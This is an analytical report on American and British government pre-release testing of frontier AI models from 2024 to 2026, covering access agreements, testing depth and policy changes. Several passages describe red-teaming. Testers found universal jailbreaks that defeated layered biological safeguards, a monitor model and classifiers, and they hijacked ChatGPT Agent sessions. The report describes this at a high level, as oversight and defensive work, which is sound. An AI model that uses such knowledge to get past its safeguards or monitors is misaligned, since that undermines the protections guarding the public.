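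The institutes also slightly changed how they described a model's output. In the Sonnet report, they explained that it usually starts with a "chain of thought". In the o1 report, they wrote only that they received "output from the model". According to the o1 system card, OpenAI was showing ChatGPT users summaries of the model's reasoning (OpenAI (2024)). The testers may have seen only such summaries, or no reasoning at all. The evidence is thin, but they would probably have mentioned reading the full reasoning of a new kind of model.

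The institutes published their findings 28 days after the launch of Sonnet and 13 days after the launch of o1. OpenAI released its system card on the same day as o1 and wrote in it that the two institutes had tested "a version" of the model, but that the results were "not included in this report". It is unknown whether the memorandum kept the results out of the card. The institutes may have wanted to publish first, or may not have finished checking their figures. They seem to have written at least part of their report before the launch, because it refers to protections that "will be implemented" in the public version.

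OpenAI did not quote a reassuring line from the test reports either. Such a line would have been hard to find, because both technical reports open with a warning that the results do not indicate whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". Because of this warning, a company cannot present the tests as a certificate, and no result could count as a failure.

The institutes shared their initial findings with each company before release, as NIST had said they would. The institutes do not record a reply from either company, and no public source connects their findings to a change in either model or a delay to either launch, though the companies may have made changes privately. By contrast, OpenAI described specific fixes after British and American tests of ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

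### Were the tests worth doing?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thought the Sonnet results raised alarming questions. The model could match or exceed human experts on some biological tasks, and publicly known methods defeated its safeguards. The group argued that in any other industry, a key product that failed its safety tests would be recalled and later versions would face long delays. No such recall or delay followed the Sonnet tests. The group wanted Congress, at a minimum, to formally authorize the institute.

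The biological half of this argument overstates the results. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts in one category of multiple-choice questions and much worse in three others. The o1 tests later showed that the multiple-choice format makes models look better than they are. Making a pathogen also takes far more than answering questions about DNA sequences, and the US AISI wanted studies of people doing real laboratory work before it drew conclusions about the practical effect.

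The group has a stronger case on the safeguards. Both institutes found that a person who tried hard enough could get past the model's refusals, and Anthropic knew this before the launch. But a delay might not have protected anyone. Other models of similar ability were already on sale, and earlier research had found their safeguards vulnerable too, so a person whom Anthropic turned away could have used one of those. If people can get past every developer's refusals, the public's main protection is that the models can't yet do anything very dangerous. The finding therefore mattered less for this version of Sonnet than for the more capable models that would follow it.

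The complaint that the tests were too short is hard to dispute, since the institutes made it themselves and asked for longer periods, more resources and observation of models in real use. Nobody has published the dates needed to judge whether the tests also came too late. A company might adjust a filter in a few days, but a finding that required retraining would have forced it to postpone the launch or release the model as it was.

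Both rounds can also be seen as practice. The institutes called their findings preliminary and devoted much of both reports to what they would do differently. By December the US AISI had doubled the number of attempts at each machine-learning task, rewritten some questions to remove the multiple-choice options, and brought in outside experts to judge how realistic the hacking challenges were. The finding that ordinary software tools could raise a model from well below expert level to slightly above it was useful to anyone who tests models.

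Anthropic and OpenAI could have run most of the published American tests themselves, since anyone can download LAB-Bench, Cybench and the benchmark of machine-learning tasks. The public still benefited from having someone other than the developer run them. The government's expertise in real attacks appears only in the o1 round, when the intelligence and security staff read the transcripts. The British contributed more that was new, because they had written most of their hacking challenges privately, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

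It is more accurate to call the tests a trial, because neither institute had the time, the version of the model or the authority that a real safety check would need, and neither claimed to. But a trial is worthwhile only if fuller tests follow and outsiders can see that they did, and the public record gives outsiders little evidence of this.

### No comparable report since

As of December 2026, the US institute has not published another report of this kind on a new OpenAI or Anthropic model. After o1, all the model evaluations NIST lists are of Chinese systems: DeepSeek's models, two versions of Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi K3. American models appear in these evaluations only for comparison. For its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, the institute, by then called CAISI, ran GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, among others, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps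 in DeepSeek AI models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the results as proof that "American AI dominates" (NIST).

CAISI could clearly still produce such reports. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards (CAISI), much the same ground as the Sonnet tests. UK AISI and CAISI also returned to the joint format in July 2026 with *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most likely reason for the difference is that the Chinese developers had made these models public, or were about to, so CAISI had no confidentiality terms to respect and no relationship with the developer to protect. It also suited the government to publicize the faults of foreign competitors.

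CAISI continued to test American models, but the companies chose what to tell the public about the results. In September 2025 NIST announced that CAISI had found security problems in systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the improvements that followed.

The Wall Street Journal reported that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on model reviews (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the decision (Khanna 2026). But the pause can't explain why no report on a new OpenAI or Anthropic model had appeared in the eighteen months before it. The pause also seems to have been incomplete. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC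 News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026)), yet NIST's list includes the Kimi K3 assessment and an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

A developer's commercial secrecy also does not rule out publication altogether. In April 2026 the UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

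## American and British access compared in 2025

After the o1 report, OpenAI and Anthropic became the main public source on how government testers used their unreleased models. On 12 September 2025 each company published an account of its work with the American and British institutes. By then the American institute had a new name and a new list of tasks.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

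On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that he would turn the US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had regulatory powers, so he was presumably objecting to the Biden administration's AI policy as a whole.

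Much of the institute's work continued. CAISI stayed inside NIST and was still to write voluntary guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers to national security. Lutnick's examples of these dangers were the first three items on Biden's list of October 2024: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He left out the fourth, "system autonomy". He also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which could exclude a danger that nobody has yet shown in a test.

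The institute's new name and tasks no longer included the word "safety". In August 2024 NIST had said the institute's purpose was to advance "the science of AI safety" and help safe innovation at home and around the world. Under Lutnick, its international job was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. He also told it to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and most of the evaluations it has published since have come from that work.

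The change was probably smaller for the two companies than it sounds, because both administrations presented testing as a service to industry. Christina Knight, the former adviser, told Frazier and colleagues that Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, used to defend the institute by arguing that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation.

Lutnick did not mention the 2024 memoranda. Shortly before the renaming, Knight, who no longer worked at the institute, described its pre-deployment access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the present tense. The best evidence is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, which reports that CAISI had early access under "a newly signed, updated agreement" covering scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after deployment. So a new version amended or replaced OpenAI's original memorandum in less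 than a year. The subjects it covers match NIST's 2024 description of the original memoranda, and OpenAI did not explain what the parties had changed.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes but does not date them, so Anthropic may still have been working under the 2024 text. Either way, both relationships survived the change of president and the renaming. Later in September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI with a year of help to American developers, a period that includes work done under the old name.

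### What OpenAI gave each institute

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how OpenAI had built the system. The team then attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

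This is the clearest public example of American testing after release leading to a repair. But by then CAISI was attacking a product that paying customers could also use, and OpenAI does not mention any special access at that stage. The early access probably still helped, because a team that already knows a system's design can spend its time on the weak points. The example also concerns the security of OpenAI's customers more than the weapons and cyberattacks that had dominated the institute's earlier work. OpenAI called the exercise "a preliminary step into a new domain".

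The UK AISI's main task, by contrast, was to test the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which it did from May 2025. OpenAI had built these protections in layers, starting with training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI model, the monitor, then checked whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI also looked for suspicious accounts and banned them. The UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the protections across a wide range of dangerous questions.

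For this work OpenAI gave them:

- reduced-safeguard versions of its models
- prototypes of protections that it had not yet released
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitor's reasoning traces

It also turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. These privileges save a great deal of time, because a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may learn why a request failed, which an ordinary attacker can't see, and can adjust the next attempt.

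The two teams met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. The British team attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the British team attacked it again. The British sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced the product's rules and how it trained the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for the July product, lists seven universal attacks found over four rounds of testing during part of this period, all of which OpenAI had patched.

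GPT-5 did slightly worse. The British testers found several ways around the model's own refusals, though the monitor flagged most of the resulting answers. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it wrote the system card. The company apparently saw no need to hold back the model, arguing that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. That is a fair point about someone starting from nothing, since the British testers had worked with bans switched off. It is less reassuring about someone who gets the finished method from another person and doesn't need to experiment.

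Some of the difference in access reflects the different work the American and British teams were doing, so it does not prove that Britain had the better deal. For example, a team trying to hijack a web-browsing agent would have little need for a policy on pathogens.

The two institutes' tasks overlapped. OpenAI gave both of them early prototypes of ChatGPT Agent to test its biological safeguards, and reports that it also gave the UK AISI access to the policy text and the monitor's reasoning. For GPT-5, both institutes tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards, and OpenAI again lists the extra material only for the UK AISI. By OpenAI's account, then, the UK AISI had deeper access than the American institute, at least on biological safeguards. The company attributed the extra access to a "longer-term collaboration".

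OpenAI also supplied the "specific queries" that both institutes used to test ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. This is useful because the company and the testers then agree on what counts as a dangerous answer, but it also means that OpenAI chose some of the questions used to test its own product.

### What Anthropic gave them

Anthropic's account, by contrast, describes the two institutes' access together. Both evaluated several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic says it gave "government red-teamers" models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. It also gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and documents on the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and the exact requests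 that the company prohibits. The red-teamers could see how the classifiers scored each attempt. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic says it patched some of them. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The public record of the 2024 tests shows no response nearly as large.

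If both institutes received everything on Anthropic's list, CAISI had reduced-safeguard models from Anthropic, and the British had better access only at OpenAI. The wording allows this reading but doesn't establish it. "Government red-teamers" could mean both teams in one sentence and only the British in the next, and Anthropic does not say which team found which weakness. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published the same day, UK AISI thanked both companies for "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's statement two weeks later did not describe CAISI's access.

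SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, also got access to models with reduced safeguards. It tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and compared it with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. So a company could be persuaded to share such a version without a memorandum with a government. Since OpenAI clearly had no general objection to sharing them, if CAISI did not get one, the most likely reasons are that it didn't ask or didn't need one for its work on product security.

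### Britain's published memoranda

Britain signed three memoranda with leading developers in 2025 and, unlike the United States, published them. The memoranda do not include the terms of the British tests.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February, and the government published it the next day. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly concerns public services, scientific research, start-ups and the AI supply chain. Under the one item on the UK AISI, Kyle's department and Anthropic are to continue their joint research into AI capabilities and security risks, and to work together on reducing those risks. The memorandum does not mention access to models, testing before release or what happens to results. Its last paragraph describes it as "voluntary, not legally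 binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July that Kyle and Sam Altman had signed the second memorandum, which is looser still. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks. This "may include expanding the existing partnership" with the UK AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. The paragraph on legal force is the same as in Anthropic's memorandum. When Kyle and Altman signed, the British had been working on OpenAI's safeguards for about two months and ChatGPT Agent was already on the market.

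The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, is the only one of the three agreements that mentions access to models. It provides for joint research "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". Rishi Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, but the memorandum omits "early" and doesn't require access before release. "Technical" suggests something more than a chat window, but the memorandum doesn't define it.

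The Google DeepMind text goes further on information sharing. The company is to exchange information with the UK AISI about "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and new security risks. A developer's records of how much AI speeds up its own research could count as such an indicator. No public description of the American memoranda mentions anything similar. But the text does not list the indicators or specify how often Google DeepMind should provide them.

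This memorandum also has a term, 36 months from the last signature. It is not legally binding either, and under its terms taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts. In all three agreements, the government that wants to test the companies' models also wants to use them in public services and attract their investment, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a bad result. The clause on contracts can't remove that incentive, though it may reassure Google's competitors.

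On the same day, the UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and work on reasoning traces and the economic effects of AI. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, add access to "our proprietary models" and research on how AI affects people socially and emotionally. They also write that the company had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023, about two years before either memorandum.

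### The terms side by side

The table compares the American memoranda with the British arrangements as they stood at the end of 2025. "Unknown" means no public source gives the term.

| Term | American memoranda | Britain with OpenAI and Anthropic | Britain with Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Memoranda of August 2024; OpenAI had an updated agreement by August 2025 | General memoranda of 2025, beside testing partnerships that already existed | General memorandum and research memorandum, December 2025 |
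| Public text | None | General memoranda only | General memorandum |
| Trigger for access | "Major new models", undefined | None in the published texts; in practice OpenAI's work with the British was continuous | None; "priority" access to frontier models |
| Depth of access | API access in 2024; prototypes from OpenAI in 2025; perhaps unprotected models from Anthropic | Reduced-safeguard models, prototypes and internal rules, according to the companies | "Priority technical access", undefined |
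| Publication of results | Terms unknown; joint reports in 2024, company accounts in 2025 | No terms in the published texts; company accounts in 2025 | Joint research publications; no terms for test results |
| Legal force | Probably not binding on access | Expressly not binding | Expressly not binding |
| Exit | Unknown | No end date or exit clause in the published texts | Ends after 36 months; no clause on leaving early |

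The British column for OpenAI and Anthropic may be incomplete, because the UK may well have testing agreements with them that nobody has published. All three published texts allow for "binding agreements" on other matters, and there are signs that some exist. Anthropic wrote of an agreement with each institute, and OpenAI of "voluntary agreements" with both. In April 2026 Reuters reported that the UK AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. The general memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic hardly fit that description, because neither provides for an evaluation. A company would presumably also want at least confidentiality terms before giving a foreign government its internal rules on biological weapons.

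If so, the usual contrast between formal American agreements and an informal British relationship no longer applied in 2025. Britain started with an informal arrangement in 2023 but probably had written terms too by 2025.

### Did a signature buy more access?

The dates suggest that access in Britain did not depend on a general agreement. The UK AISI's detailed work on OpenAI's safeguards started in May 2025, before the July memorandum, and Google DeepMind had been sharing models for two years before its own. Outsiders cannot rule out an earlier, unpublished testing agreement.

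In the United States, testing may have required a signed agreement, since the first known American tests of unreleased models came about two months after the memoranda. But the agreements do not explain how much access testers received. OpenAI had written terms with the American institute in 2024 and newer ones in 2025, yet it still described giving the British more access. It seems that an agreement allows testing to begin, and that the depth of access then depends on what the testers are able to do with it.

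The British had a large advantage in resources. The UK AISI lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. At the 2024 exchange rate, its annual funding is more than eight times the $10 million that Congress first gave the American institute, although the figures are for different years. Weekly meetings and repeated rounds of attack require people who can stay on one project for months, so an office with a handful of specialists would have trouble using such access even if a company offered it.

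Independent reporting supports the view that the British staff are skilled testers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got a model to give instructions for making a lethal mixture after it had first refused. The team had also recently broken through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A company can learn things from such testers that its own staff may miss, which gives it a selfish reason to share more. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that the Americans had skilled testers too. The two institutes probably differed in how many testers they had and how long each could spend on one company's systems.

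Trust is harder to separate from money, since a well-funded institute can build a longer record of keeping secrets. Hiring former OpenAI staff may help, but it can't explain much of the difference because both institutes did so. Jade Leung, the UK AISI's vice-chair, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, describes the British institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels. That reputation has not guaranteed access. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

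The two institutes' access was also partly connected. NIST described the 2025 work as done "in partnership with" the UK AISI, and the White House's memorandum of understanding with Britain provides for staff exchanges between the institutes. If the Americans could rely on the British to test biological safeguards, it would make sense for them to work on other problems, such as hijacked agents. The difference in access would then reflect a division of labour, not less trust in CAISI from the companies. This explanation fits the public record about as well as the one about money does.

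### How far to believe the companies

Nearly all of the detail about access in 2025 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They had good reason to describe the cooperation warmly, since it made their products look well tested and voluntary testing look sufficient. They also chose which findings to mention. Their two September accounts describe many weaknesses that the companies fixed but mention no requests for access that they refused.

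The companies' accounts are still credible on some points. OpenAI admitted that outsiders could have hijacked its customers' sessions, and Anthropic admitted that testers had repeatedly defeated its filters, which companies don't usually invent. The UK AISI also backed up the general claim of deep access, and OpenAI would have taken a risk by publishing a false list of what the institute had received alongside the institute's own statement. It is reasonable to believe that the institute received roughly what OpenAI says it did.

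The accounts give much less evidence of how safe the products became. OpenAI reports the UK AISI's view that the safeguards were "substantially strengthened", but the institute did not repeat that judgement in its own short post. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities external testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The seven patched attacks could mean that the testers had found nearly every vulnerability, or that others probably remained. Finding out which would require a new attempt to attack the finished product, but OpenAI said only that it would share the updated system with the testers.

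The accounts also don't show what access CAISI lacked. The GPT-5 card gives SecureBio's scores and the number of hours that FAR.AI, another private group, spent attacking the model, but its passage on government testing gives neither CAISI's results nor the time it spent. In 2024 the institutes reported the limits of their own tests, but nobody published a comparably detailed account from the testers in 2025. OpenAI may have given CAISI everything it wanted, or it may have refused a request for the monitor's reasoning.

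## New terms and new claims to test first, 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that these built on earlier partnerships, which "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. NIST didn't name the earlier partners, but a spokesperson told Axios that they were Anthropic and OpenAI.

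OpenAI reported a "newly signed, updated agreement" in August 2025, after the Action Plan came out, so the renegotiated OpenAI agreement that NIST announced in May 2026 may already have been nine months old. The May announcement is the first clear public sign that Anthropic was no longer working under its original memorandum.

### What NIST disclosed in May

The most useful new information is that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Nobody had said this publicly about the American institute in 2024, and the companies' accounts of 2025 left it uncertain. These developers probably included OpenAI or Anthropic, because the other three had only just signed. CAISI may have worked with those three informally before, however. "Frequently" also describes a habit rather than a requirement, so a company could stop supplying such models without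 breaking any term that NIST has made public.

NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". If CAISI did all of these under its agreements with developers, as the wording suggests, it had averaged about two a month since the autumn of 2024. The total is hard to interpret, because an evaluation could be a few days' work on one filter or a long study of a new flagship model. The institute has published full reports on only two of the models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

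The mention of unreleased models is relevant to any company that keeps its best model for its own staff. CAISI had evidently tested some models that the public still could not use in May 2026. Those models may have been a week from launch, or their developers may have had no plans to release them. NIST did not say that a developer has to tell CAISI when such a model exists.

In 2024 NIST referred to an unspecified "range of risk areas". In 2026 it wrote of "national security-related capabilities and risks", which is narrower but still doesn't list specific risks. It also added a purpose that the 2024 announcement didn't mention, which was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A developer that submits a model for a safety test may therefore also help officials work out how far ahead of China the United States is.

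Evaluators from across government may now take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. Other agencies had already helped with the o1 tests in 2024, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the memorandum provided for it. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which would let officials ask the classified questions that British testers had to avoid in 2023. Presumably a copy of the model then has to run on computers that the government has approved for classified work, but NIST did not explain who controls that copy.

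The UK AISI is missing from the announcement. In 2024 NIST had named it as a close partner in giving feedback to the companies.

| Open question from 2024 | What NIST disclosed in May 2026 | Still publicly unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Models not yet "publicly available", some of them still unreleased in May | A definition, a threshold, any duty to report a new model |
| How early? | Nothing | A minimum period for testing |
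| What can testers see? | Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards; classified testing is possible | Any right to those versions, to the weights or to reasoning traces |
| Which dangers? | Those related to national security | A list |
| Who learns the results? | Evaluators from other agencies may take part | Sharing with Britain, publication, the company's say over either |
| What follows a bad result? | "Voluntary product improvements" | A duty to reply, a public warning, a second test |
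| How can a party leave? | Nothing | The notice period and what happens to unpublished results |

NIST wrote that the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. Flexibility is sensible, but NIST could also have been politely saying that the parties still had not agreed on numbers.

### The thirty-day window

Four weeks later, the government specified a period for early access, in an executive order rather than in the memoranda. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The framework would let a developer give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".

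The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected companies, a detail that is easy to miss. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), for example, describes the period as 30 days before general release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from 2 August. If the 30 days ran back from general release, officials would have to wait until 2 October, a month after the first outside companies got it. The order therefore addresses a weakness in the 2024 wording, under which chosen customers might have been using a model for months before its "public release".

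It does less about models that never leave the company. Developers can ask officials whether a model "under development" is covered, but the 30 days are counted from a planned release, which these models don't have.

The White House had considered a longer period. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The length of the period affects what kind of work testers can do. The UK AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 lasted from May until August, about as long as the draft would have allowed. In 30 days, a team could probably manage a thorough set of tests and a round or two of fixes.

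The order does not mention CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department is involved only through the director of NIST, who is one of the officials consulted. BGR notes that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of that consultation. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the order, so CAISI's own agreements remain the main known route for testing biological and chemical risks.

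Under the order, this part cannot be used to require a licence or any other approval for new models. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so if an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have to rely on the framework's own terms or on other law.

### An unpublished framework

The White House framework was to set out rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, disloyal insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are missing from the public record of the 2024 memoranda. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmarking process for cyber capabilities but not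 the framework itself. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day the administration went over the framework with the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. The three people could not say whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner".

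A few terms became public anyway. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, whose weights the developer publishes. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the same account and adds that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final. The exemption is easier to understand as industrial policy than as part of an effort to find dangers before release, since nobody can withdraw published weights. Nvidia and Meta had campaigned against early restrictions on open models, and Chinese developers, who make many of them, were unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

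Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the White House was in effect running a soft compliance system. In her view, companies have no room to refuse once officials decide that a model threatens national security.

Events in June support her. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export control directive to bar anyone who was not a US national from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, Chatham House reports. The department lifted the directive on 30 June. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit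 next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports, citing two people who spoke to CNBC, that companies also came to need official approval for the lists of partners that could use their strongest models. The White House called participation voluntary.

A developer that turned down a request for early access would therefore know that the same department could cut off its foreign customers. This gives companies a strong reason to comply with the memoranda even though they aren't binding.

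The secrecy drew complaints. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models. In September, organizations from the left and the right called for the framework's release, warning of "a loss of public trust", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The officials' case for secrecy is strongest for the classified threshold, because an adversary could learn from it which capabilities worry the government. Their case is much weaker for details such as the number of days the government may hold a model, which the order had already made public.

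### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the next document, which was public but had little to do with access. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its name as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

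Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls worked, and have a committee of its board review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster's report, *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央视新闻, 2026), also mentions an internal team to keep the controls running and fix problems. It says the companies are to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and meet regularly to work on standards.

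None of these steps involves giving a model to the government. The external auditor examines the company's procedures, not what its model can do, and sends its report to the company's board. Companies could likewise meet the White House commitments of July 2023 by hiring private specialists. The accord's signatories also differ from the companies known to have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft agreed to government testing in May but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it without any publicly known testing agreement.

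The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". But Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

### From CAISI to CAISSI

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of that name describes the center's job much as before. It is still the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

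A change in who directs the staff could matter more to the companies than the name. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a summary of that story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run it around the time of the May agreements.

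In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News's version added that the center had no permanent leader by then. In the spring, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days as director, and Chris Fall replaced him.

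None of this requires changing the agreements' wording. But the companies signed with an office inside NIST, a measurement agency, and their test results may now go to people who advise the president on whether to restrict a product. Anthropic has particular reason to care, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk" while evaluators from across government could take part in tests of its models. A company in that position might disclose fewer weaknesses than it would to technicians who report only to NIST.

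The arrangement could also give test results more influence. The institute's findings in 2024 had no visible effect on either launch, whereas the White House can act on results that reach it. But informal reporting makes it hard for a company, or anyone else, to know who is responsible for a decision.

CAISSI still works in public on methods. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for uplift studies.

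### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed to let selected organizations use its strongest models to secure their software. It did not give the UK AISI the model before release, although comparable American organizations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

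The Financial Times wrongly called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the British institute before launch. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test in 2024. But by 2026 British testing before launch had become normal. In April the institute had evaluated a preview of the original Mythos and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That result made its successor an obvious model to test.

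British officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The spokesperson added that AI risks "do not stop at national borders".

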